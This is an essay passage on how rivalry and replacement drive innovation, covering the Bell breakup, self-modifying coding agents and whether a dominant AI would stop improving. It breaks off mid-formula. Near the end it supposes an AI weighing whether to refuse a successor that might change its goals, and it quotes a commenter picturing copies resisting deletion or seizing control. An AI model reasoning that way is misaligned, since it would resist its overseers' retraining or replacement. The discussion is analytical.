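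Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents by American inventors in Bell's fields with their patents in similar technologies where Bell was not active. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. That amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year between 1982 and 1990. Inventors also explored more kinds of technology. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose by 8.9 percent.

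Bell produced 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent, while other inventors' gain was roughly eleven times as large. The number of top inventions that Bell patented did not fall, although many people at the time had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs.

| | Court order of 1956 | Breakup of 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders gained | Free use of Bell's existing patents | A chance to sell to Bell's former local companies |
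| Innovation in telecommunications | No increase | 19% more patents |
| Innovation in other industries | 17% more citations of Bell's patents across all fields, with the increase outside telecommunications | Used as the comparison |
| Bell's own innovation | Fewer patents building on its earlier ones; more focus on telecommunications | 24% fewer patents, but as many top inventions |

Watzinger and Schnitzer also checked whether Bell was a special case by studying the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport to shut out other refiners, much as Bell used its local networks. After the breakup, patenting in oil technologies rose by about 15 percent compared with similar technologies.

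Patents are an imperfect measure of improvement. The transistor probably mattered more than thousands of ordinary patents, and nobody can tell from a count of top inventions over eight years whether Bell Labs would have produced another transistor over the following thirty. Companies may patent more when they face more competitors, just to protect themselves. But research spending in the industry rose after the breakup too, so the extra patents probably reflect real work. The economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes found in 1996 that productivity also rose among telecommunications equipment makers as the industry opened up, mainly because capital moved to the more productive plants.

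Bell produced great inventions for decades without a rival, so the threat of replacement is not necessary for innovation. But innovation in its field rose by about a fifth when outsiders could reach its customers, so Bell's own inventions had not made up for the innovation its dominance prevented.

The gains from the 1956 order are harder to credit to replacement. The start-ups that benefited built on Bell's knowledge, but they succeeded in industries where Bell had never been active, so they did not replace it. The best arrangement for innovation may have been a large, secure laboratory that had to give away its results. However, Bell had to license only its existing patents for free and could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. If it had expected to give away every future invention too, it might have spent less on research.

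### When knowledge spreads more slowly

American industry may have moved in the opposite direction since then. New firms have become rarer, and since about 2000 leading firms have kept their places longer. Akcigit and Sina Ates argued in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2019) that the main cause is weaker knowledge diffusion, meaning that other firms learn more slowly from the leaders.

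In their model, each industry has a leader and a follower, and an entrant can take the follower's place. A follower can catch up through its own research or by learning what the leader knows, for example when a patent expires. If the follower does no research but has a 20 percent chance each year of learning the leader's technology, the leader's advantage lasts five years on average. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the advantage lasts ten years.

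When learning slows, leaders get further ahead and can charge higher prices. Followers that are far behind try less hard, and leaders with no close rival can also put in less effort. Fewer people start firms, because a new firm also begins behind the leader and can expect to stay there longer. Industries where two firms are level become less common, and in such models these are the industries where competition drives the most innovation.

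Akcigit and Ates compared slower diffusion with lower company taxes, larger research subsidies and higher costs of entry as explanations for the changes since 1980. Each alternative could account for some of the changes, but slower diffusion accounted for more of them at once, including higher profits, fewer new firms and less movement of workers between firms. They also pointed out that the firms with the most patents were receiving a growing share of new patents.

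Nobody measures diffusion directly, which weakens the argument. Akcigit and Ates inferred that diffusion had slowed because a slowdown in their model produces the changes they observed, but some cause outside the model might produce them too. The explanation fits well with James Bessen's evidence on large firms' private software, which competitors cannot buy or easily copy. It also fits the Bell case, where free access to a leader's patents mainly helped small and new firms.

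If Akcigit and Ates are right, a policy that only makes it cheaper to start a firm would do little good, because new firms would still learn too little from the leaders. They would be like the entrants in the ten-firm example that know only what the average firm knows.

### Generative AI and new firms

Generative AI is a recent shock that could affect both the cost of starting a firm and access to knowledge. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares American industries before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It measures an industry's exposure by how often people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the tasks its workers do. Start-up formation rose by 20 percent in highly exposed industries relative to less exposed ones. The difference was already clear in early 2023 and grew afterwards.

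Some of the new firms sell products that depend on generative AI, while others use it to do ordinary work with fewer people. Exposed start-ups opened with about 25 percent fewer employees than they otherwise would have. But there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms in these industries by 7 percent and average earnings by 5 percent. More of them also opened in places with little venture capital.

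Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups that opened between 2018 and 2021. A firm whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI would have cut its workforce by 8 percent, mostly by losing junior staff. The average firm was 31 percent exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent. More exposed firms also wrote more software and became more likely to have high sales per employee. In the most exposed markets, the number of new start-ups rose by 6 percent, and the jobs they created roughly made up for those lost at existing start-ups.

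The shrinking firms in this apparent case of creative destruction were themselves only a few years old, and they shrank because their remaining staff could do more. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether start-ups were taking business from large established companies. Their results support the idea that existing firms can improve themselves with a new technology at least as strongly as the idea that new firms replace them.

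Official applications to start a business give a similar but more mixed picture. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) found that applications grew more between October 2022 and March 2026 in sectors more exposed to AI, and that the difference persisted from the spring of 2024. Applications rose by 46 percent in professional and technical services and by 7 percent in construction. But finance and insurance, the most exposed sector, also saw a rise of only 7 percent. Across the economy, applications from people who planned to pay wages fell. Many of the new businesses may therefore consist of one person using AI, and such firms will add little to an industry's productivity unless some of them grow.

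Start-ups that do grow may not remain rivals for long. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a study by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that large established companies often buy AI start-ups. It also finds that prices rise faster relative to costs where firms patent more AI technology, especially in information and communications. As Salant showed, the prospect of a sale can encourage outsiders to invent while leaving the incumbent in place. The buyer may bring a start-up's technology to more customers or shelve it, and a count of purchases doesn't show which happened.

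Competition is more visible among the companies that build the AI models. In a separate 2026 report, the OECD found that specialized developers were competing with the large technology companies, that models were getting better and cheaper, and that rivals had repeatedly contested the technological lead. It still saw serious risks to competition in the rest of the industry. Models have improved rapidly amid strong rivalry, but there is no similar market with a single developer for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement the rivalry caused.

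## Experiments with AI systems: populations of variants against one system improving itself

Researchers can use AI to approximate an experiment that is impossible with a real industry, rerunning its history with only one firm. They can let a program rewrite itself many times, then repeat the run without other variants to choose from, to see how far a single line of self-improvement gets.

An AI system can get better in three ways. It can change itself, as Live-SWE-Agent does when it improves its own tools during a programming task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls Live-SWE-Agent the first software agent to do this continuously while running. Developers can replace a system with a newly trained successor. They can also keep many variants at once, copy and alter the better ones, and drop the rest.

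Much of the recent work on variants follows population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. They trained many copies of a neural network in parallel, each with different settings, such as how fast it learns. At intervals, they replaced the weakest copies with duplicates of the strongest and slightly altered the duplicates' settings. Because the duplication is exact, everything the strongest copies have learned passes to the next generation, unlike in an industry of firms.

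### An agent that rewrites its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools, such as a command line and a text editor. Because the program is itself code, the agent can edit it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent and let it and its descendants make 80 new versions. The language models inside the agents never changed.

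The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
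2. Have that agent study the records of its own test results, propose one new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The agents gave themselves better editing tools, which could view a few lines of a file or replace one phrase without rewriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

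On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the run, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is probably more reliable, because picking the best of many agents by their scores on 50 tasks partly selects for luck.

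### Removing the archive

Zhang and colleagues then ran three reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps an archive, but the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

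With an archive of variants to choose from, the system made about 60 percent of its full gain even when the agent writing the changes never improved. Self-modification, in which improved agents write the next changes, added the remaining 10 points or so, but it achieved almost nothing without the archive.

However, the version without an archive is a poor stand-in for a sensible system improving itself. It had to build on its latest version even when that version scored worse than the one before, and could go back only if the latest version could no longer edit code at all. Bad changes were common even in the full system, where nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code. An engineer working on a single product would test each change and undo the ones that failed.

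The version that always modifies the best agent comes closer to this, and it achieved about two thirds of the full gain on both benchmarks. Most of the archive's benefit therefore seems to come from being able to reject bad changes, which a single careful system could also do. The remaining third comes from going back to weaker versions that eventually lead to better ones. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

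These shares are rough. On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 tasks and the best-agent version solved 15. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got similar results (an average of 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3), but they report no repeats of the reduced versions. The failure of the version without an archive is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gaps could be.

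Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing repeat runs in *Hyperagents*. They extended the DGM so that agents could also rewrite the procedure for deciding what to change, and they ran each version five times on two new tasks. In one, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. The table gives the median scores, out of 1.

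| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Archive without self-modification | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Self-modification without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent scored zero only for answering in the wrong format. Much of the early improvement was learning to use the right one. Some runs without an archive evidently learned this, since that version's 95 percent confidence interval reaches 0.560. But the full system did significantly better than both reduced versions on both tasks.

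*Hyperagents* also reports evidence that a system became better at improving, which firms' job records could not have shown. The researchers applied the improvement procedures that had evolved on these two tasks to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The evolved procedures produced much better graders within 50 attempts, while the original procedure typically produced no improvement.

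### Judging agents by their descendants

An agent's score only weakly predicts how well its descendants will do, a problem related to heritability. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the scores that earlier systems used to choose agents and the best later result among each agent's descendants. Their system, HGM, chooses agents by the pooled test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 45 percent of tasks and its descendants average 50, while another solves 48 percent and its descendants average 40. HGM would tend to build on the first agent, whereas the DGM would tend to build on the second because its own score is higher.

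Wang and colleagues compared HGM with the DGM and with SICA, an earlier self-improving agent. SICA was the model for the DGM's best-agent version, so it is the closest system here to a single lineage that keeps its successes. All three systems started from the same agent and had the same limit of 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
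| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| HGM | 56.7% | 30.5% |

On SWE-bench, SICA solved two fewer tasks than the DGM and four fewer than HGM, even though it ran into repeated errors after using 45 percent of its budget. On Polyglot, it came within two percentage points of the DGM in about a quarter of the computing time. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. SICA's single lineage, which can reject bad changes, therefore did about as well as the DGM's archive, though HGM led on both benchmarks.

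*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which separate lineages learn from one another, much as firms imitate competitors. An agent that has failed a task can study the record of another lineage's attempt at it and adapt whatever worked to its own code. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this raised the score from 68.3 to 78.3 percent. HGM reached 73.3 percent, again a difference of only three tasks.

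A larger test suggests that further generations of edits add only modestly to a good first round of selection. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compared HGM with the best of 96 early edits, none more than two generations from the original agent. It ran each method twelve times and scored the winners on tasks not used to choose them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the original agent solved 57.4 percent of the Polyglot tasks, the best early edit 60.6 percent and HGM's choice 64.0 percent. On HumanEval+, an easier benchmark, the figures were 82.3, 85.1 and 86.5 percent. Across two models and two benchmarks, the best early edit achieved between two fifths and two thirds of HGM's gain, with about 70 percent as many tests.

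### AlphaEvolve and its simpler rivals

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, the variants are programs that solve a particular problem, and they do not modify themselves. People supply the problem and an automatic way to score answers. A language model, which stays the same throughout, writes new programs based on earlier ones that the system selects for a mixture of quality and variety.

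The method has produced discoveries such as faster ways to multiply matrices and an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size. But these discoveries do not show which part of the system was responsible for them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two much simpler methods. One asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other also shows the model earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully.

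With a budget of $20 a problem, the second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of nine mathematical problems. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. The clearest exception was the sphere problem, where neither simple method got beyond 438 spheres.

Reformulating the problem improved results more than changing the search method did. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other methods reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. None of the systems could have made this change, because they were not allowed to alter the formulation.

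Gideoni and colleagues also found that selection works badly when the tests are noisy. They had several systems design agents for competition mathematics and choose the best by its score on about a hundred questions. The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on new questions, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The new questions were probably harder, but the simple method's accuracy fell only about half as much, so many of the winners had scored well mostly by luck.

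Some of the later progress in such runs may not need a population either. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that on mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of a single program from the middle of a run often matches or beats the run's final result.

All these methods still generate many candidates and keep the best, so the evidence against elaborate populations does not show that a system can improve without selection. The DGM's archive resembles selection inside one company more than competition between companies, because its agents share a model, a budget and an owner, and none has profits to protect.

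### What the agents could not change

Researchers chose the goals and the tests in all these experiments. In the DGM, they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. An agent that got better at programming probably also got better at rewriting itself, because both are programming tasks, but few other skills would help an agent rewrite itself in this way. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied the original DGM to paper review and robot training without adapting it by hand, its median score was zero on both.

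The runs were also short. The DGM made 80 new agents on SWE-bench in about two weeks, too few to tell whether progress would have continued, stopped or sped up. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Most importantly, no agent retrained the language model inside it, so these experiments leave out any gains from improving the model. In the DGM experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a simple starting agent solved 20 percent of its SWE-bench tasks. The starting agent solved 40 percent in the HGM experiment with GPT-5 mini, and 68.3 percent in Liu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.6, a model from 2026. The task samples differ and the starting agents may too, but newer models seem to have raised the starting score by more than agents gained from 80 rounds of rewriting.

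The two kinds of improvement can also reinforce each other. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original agent, which scored 19.0 percent, no better than before. The same model scored 59.5 percent in the agent that the DGM had evolved.

### New models from the same developers

Leading AI models improve mainly by replacement. A developer trains a new model, moves its customers to it and eventually withdraws the old one. The new model's internal structure may have little in common with the old one's, but the developer keeps its staff, data, software and experience, so most of what carries over between generations does so through the company.

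The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks AI models with its Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Around the start of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48, the technology news site The Decoder reported. Google then took first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

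The lead changed again in the autumn. On October 28, Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google's latest model had taken first place, nine points above the model it succeeded. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released nine days later, ranked third, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

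In less than a year, newer models replaced every model in the top three, but the three developers stayed the same. As with shops and retail chains, the progress looks like replacement if one counts models and like self-improvement if one counts developers. Only ranks at a given moment are comparable, because the tests change. In June alone, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, dropped one and reweighted the rest.

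These three developers make their own successful models obsolete several times a year, although Arrow's replacement effect might suggest they would be slow to do so. The most likely reason is that a rival would otherwise make those models obsolete within weeks, but a year of rankings isn't enough to rule out that the developers would have moved as fast without rivals.

### Models that help to build their successors

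A model that cannot retrain itself may still help its developer train the next one. That work includes writing code and deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the second skill on eight AI research problems. The same coding agent carried out every experiment, so the results depended on how well a model chose and interpreted experiments, not on how well it programmed. The study compared 20 models with 24 human experts who had the same computing budgets.

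The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to get equally far. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight problems (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has not sped up in the same way.

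If models keep improving at this rate, each generation could speed up work on the next. But the problems in *TasteVal* were easy to check and small enough to run on a single chip. The models made progress by refining known methods rather than finding new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn also set the problems themselves, so they did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

Two other studies suggest that models are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers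 published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches. However, both studies measure agreement with human researchers, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would also score badly.

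## What this implies for a single dominant AI

If AI models become good at helping build their successors, one developer might get too far ahead for any rival to catch up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called runaway self-improvement by machines an "intelligence explosion". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that the company Recursive now openly aims to build self-improving superintelligence. An AI system that nobody could displace, or one developer's line of such systems, would be like a firm that no entrant can threaten.

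The record of firms suggests an argument that such an AI would stop improving:

1. Improvement among organizations comes mainly from better ones replacing worse ones, because organizations are bad at improving themselves.
2. An AI would be bad at improving itself for the same reasons.
3. No rival can replace a single dominant AI.
4. Its improvement will therefore stall.

The first premise is too strong. Estimates for the American economy attribute between two fifths and four fifths of growth, depending on the data, to firms improving their own products. Bell Labs invented the transistor when no rival could replace the Bell System. The evidence better supports the weaker claims that advanced firms improve faster when rivals threaten them and that there is little sign of firms becoming steadily better at innovating. If both are true of AI, a system without rivals would still improve, but more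 slowly than one with rivals, and perhaps at a steady pace instead of an accelerating one.

### Whether organizations rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that biospheres and industries with many competitors accumulate innovations and grow, while individual organisms, firms, empires, legal systems and large computer programs "rot", meaning that they become harder to change and eventually decline. He asks whether a world government would rot too. His essay does not discuss AI, but a dominant AI would also have no outside competitors, which is the feature of world government that worries him.

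Hanson, who worked as a software engineer for nine years, explains the mechanism in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Programmers try to build a program from separate parts so they can change one without touching the others. But a new feature or a new kind of computer often requires matching changes in several parts, which then have to stay matched. A program with ten parts has 45 possible links between pairs, and each link makes later changes harder. Programmers can tidy up the structure, but Hanson says that repeated tidying becomes less effective, and eventually they start from scratch. He thinks firms go through something similar as they accumulate rules that have to fit together.

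His evidence on firms is mixed. He accepts the finding of Daepp and colleagues that a company's risk of dying hardly depends on its age. To show that firms rot, he cites *Firm age, productivity, and intangible capital*, a study of Japanese firms between 1995 and 2015 by Hosono, Takizawa and Yamanouchi. It found that older firms grow more slowly, with growth falling to zero 30 to 40 years after founding. But it also found that productivity rises until a firm is about 30, largely because young firms build up knowledge of how to organize their work. These firms improved themselves for three decades and then plateaued, which supports the idea that improvement stalls more than the idea that firms decay.

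Hanson also cites two studies for his claim that innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate an industry. Both concern an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation, in which very strong competition can also reduce innovation. They are therefore better evidence against having a single firm than for having as many firms as possible.

Hanson's best example is software, and he says that Google rewrites practically all of its software every three years. But the company that owns a program usually survives the rewrite, so a system can keep improving even if every part of it rots, as long as something replaces the parts.

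### Whether states age

Hanson later added to his essay a study by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The study covered 324 states, according to a Santa Fe Institute summary, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), which contrasts them with people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years after infancy. Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few lasted much longer than usual. Tim Lenton, one of the researchers, said that some societies survived crises but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

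The sample stops at 1800, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), partly because many more recent states still exist and partly because modern states work differently. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* covers 1919 to 2015 and finds the opposite pattern. States more than 200 years old had, on average, less than a thirtieth as much unrest as states under nine years old. But a state can survive unrest, and many young states were poor former colonies, so their age may not have caused the difference.

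| Organizations | What researchers measured | As the organizations get older |
|---|---|---|
| Listed North American companies, 1950–2009 | Risk of disappearing | Roughly constant |
| Japanese firms, 1995–2015 | Productivity | Rises until about age 30, then levels off |
| Premodern states | Risk of ending | Rises for two centuries, then levels off |
| Modern states, 1919–2015 | Unrest | Falls |

Studies of political regimes have not found a general law of ageing either. *Cliophysics* found that in some countries the risk of failure is high for new regimes, lower for a while, and high again for old ones, but other countries follow different patterns. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (2026) found that many regimes change quickly while others last unusually long.

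The closest comparison to a dominant AI is an empire that few rivals could conquer. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. Neighbours annexed 70 percent of them, and the other 30 percent collapsed internally after their elites outgrew the positions available. The largest empires were the hardest to conquer, but all of them collapsed from within. The simulation assumes that all farming states are prone to such crises, so it cannot show that they are inevitable. However, *Cliopatria*, a database of historical political entities since 3400 BCE, also shows that states became much larger after 500 BCE without lasting longer. Most, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries.

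Some models attribute decline to something that builds up over time. In *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026), a limiting factor accumulates as an empire ages, faster in overseas empires than in most land empires. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states may lose resilience because of environmental damage, inequality, institutions that extract wealth from the population, or growing complexity. Of these, only growing complexity has an obvious counterpart inside an AI.

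### Which causes would affect an AI

An AI that edited its own code for years could become too tangled to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a warning, since nearly half of its new agents could no longer edit code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines what a system must be able to do for self-improvement to compound instead of degenerating. But an AI developer has remedies that a company's managers lack. The developer can restore an earlier copy of the AI, whereas a company that reorganizes badly cannot return to exactly how it was before the change. The developer can also train a new model from scratch and keep the old one's data.

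Yudkowsky's objection to selection among companies is that inheritance between them is weak. This would be much less of a problem for AIs, because a computer can copy an AI exactly. Human institutions also seem to inherit more than his argument suggests. *Modernization without the End of History* (2026) finds that a political regime's chance of survival depends on which family of institutions it descends from, and that the apparent effects of income and democracy largely disappear after accounting for this.

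Whether Arrow's replacement effect applies depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. In Arrow's example, where an invention cuts the cost of a product from 60 to 50, a monopolist gains 225 and an outside inventor gains 400. Suppose an AI runs the industry for its customers' benefit and sells at cost. The difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay rises from 800 to 1,250, so the invention is worth 450 to this AI, more than to either the monopolist or the inventor. The replacement effect disappears because the AI has no profits to protect. An AI that maximizes its owner's profits would have the same weak incentive as any other monopolist.

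An AI with no interest in profit might still refuse to be replaced, because a successor could have different goals. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of things that would help an intelligent system achieve almost any goal, which includes both greater intelligence and keeping its present goals. These two conflict if making the system more intelligent might also change its goals.

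Suppose an AI expects to achieve 80, as measured by its own goals, and a successor would achieve 100 if it kept those goals and nothing if it did not. The AI should accept the successor only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the successor will keep its goals. If the successor could achieve 400, any chance above 20 percent would be enough. A secure AI, like Arrow's monopolist, therefore has less reason to refuse a large improvement than a small one.

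If the AI expected a rival to cut its achievement from 80 to 40, it should accept the successor worth 100 once it was more than 40 percent sure that its goals would survive. The threat of replacement would therefore speed up improvement by making the AI take bigger risks with its goals.

An AI that cares only about its present goals would therefore normally reject a successor it knew had different goals. It could still improve its tools or hardware, since that need not affect its goals. Its developers might also have designed it to let people decide whether to replace it. Boudry argues that AI systems should never resist when people switch them off or reprogram them. If developers achieve this, the AI's interest in its own survival no longer limits improvement, but the developers' incentives still do.

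### Rivals inside one system

The third premise is true of outside rivals by definition, but an AI could create its own rivals. It could run a thousand variants of itself, compare their work, copy the best and retire the rest, much as American retail chains replaced poor stores with good ones.

Institutions have also arranged to replace parts of themselves. *Institutional Senescence*, an essay from 2020, calls this "planned institutional death". One of its examples is the ancient jubilee, which cancelled all debts every fifty years. Another is the organization that sets internet standards, which gives each working group a task and a deadline and then dissolves it. The essay also points out that an election replaces the government but leaves most officials in place, so some old problems survive, while replacing the officials too would destroy useful knowledge. Similarly, an AI could retire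 a model and keep the model's records, but those records might contain the mistakes that led to its retirement.

Internal selection also depends on accurate evaluation. A chain's managers learn which stores are poor from customers, who have no reason to share the managers' opinions. An AI that designs both the variants and the tests may favour variants that share its own mistakes. Running more tests helps if the results are merely noisy, but if the tests measure something that only looks like success, more testing will select for it more strongly.

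The AI can test its answers to practical questions in the world, because a bridge stands or falls whatever its designer believes. Benthall argues that a system making predictions can improve the accuracy and speed of its calculations only up to a limit, and cannot reason its way to better starting assumptions without evidence. To keep improving, it eventually needs faster hardware and better data from outside. A system with no outside access would soon reach these limits, but a dominant AI could probably build its own computers and run its own experiments. It would find it much harder to test whether its goals were good, because no experiment can show what it ought to want.

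Someone must also be willing to fund the variants. In an economy, the founder of a new firm needs only one willing backer. Suppose each potential backer has a 10 percent chance of seeing the merit in an unusual idea. If twenty of them decide independently, the idea has an 88 percent chance of being funded. A dominant AI resembles a single backer unless it lets different parts of itself spend money without asking permission. One reader of Hanson's essay suggested that centralized systems succeed when their parts can succeed or fail independently.

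Powerful variants of an AI might not accept being retired. In the discussion of *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, one commenter imagined copying himself onto thousands of computers and taking over the world. Others replied that the copies would soon diverge and become more like identical twins than one person. A copy facing deletion "for the greater good" might resist, or try to take control of the others. An AI that ran powerful enough variants could accidentally create a rival and lose its dominance.

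Finally, the variants may all make the same mistakes. If ten independently built systems each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about one in ten million. For ten identical copies, the chance is still 20 percent. For variants trained on similar data, it would be in between. A dominant AI could deliberately build very different variants, but it would have to keep supporting lines of work that looked inferior for a long time. The Bell System's record is discouraging, since its own research did not make up for the inventions it lost by shutting out other companies.

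For tasks with clear results, such as writing faster programs or designing better chips, internal selection could probably keep an AI improving for a long time. Internal selection is much less reliable where success is hard to recognize.

### Why no company has exploded

Benthall's blog post treated organizations as existing superintelligences, yet none has pulled far ahead of all the others. In the discussion that followed, a commenter added that any artificial superintelligence would have to compete with them.

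The main reply is that companies are superhuman in only one respect. AISafety.info uses Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster, groups that can do more together, and minds that think better, and places companies in the second category. A company can design every part of a smartphone because people can divide the work. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* likewise finds companies superhuman only on tasks that can be split between many people, and no better than a very able human on other tasks.

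*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* points out that the American and Chinese governments are larger and more powerful than any company. They have not gone through runaway self-improvement either. But governments, like companies, are run by ordinary human minds, so this is little further evidence against runaway self-improvement in AI.

Commenters on Benthall's post named two further limits. A company can hire and train people but cannot redesign their brains, and its members communicate slowly. One commenter estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits a second, while the optic nerve carries 10 million. Others objected that companies do improve the tools they use to improve themselves. For example, the developers of Eclipse, a program for writing software, use it to write better versions of the program.

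The outcome therefore depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first improvement adds one point, and each later one is nine tenths as large as the one before. The total never reaches ten points, however many improvements follow. If each is instead a tenth larger than the one before, the first fifty add up to about 1,160 points. One commenter thought companies were far below the level at which improvements would sustain themselves. Another replied that economies do grow exponentially, by a few percent a year. Exponential growth can be slow, however, and its speed depends on both the size of the improvements and how often they arrive.

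Replacement alone does not limit that speed. Suppose all progress comes from replacing old systems with new ones, each 8 percent better than the last.

| How often a better system replaces the old one | Growth in a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Every four years | 1.9% | 36 years |
| Twice a year | 16.6% | 4.5 years |
| Every month | 152% | 9 months |

(The formula for average growth used in the growth models gives 15.4 percent for replacements twice a year. Over a full year this compounds to 16.6 percent.)

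The best-known AI developers already replace their leading models several times a year. A new company takes longer to displace an old one because it has to raise money, hire people, build premises and win customers. So even if all improvement among firms came from replacement, this would not explain why no firm has had runaway improvement. The explanation must be that the steps are too small or too slow, or that each one makes the next harder.

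One reason may be that useful tools depend on the work of many people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) discusses Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky puts more weight on how quickly and directly one improvement feeds into the next. A million copies of one AI might serve as such a community if they differed enough to have different insights.

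Another reason may be that improvement gets harder. In the model that Benthall takes from Bostrom, the growth of intelligence, *I*, is the effort put into improving it, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, *R*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

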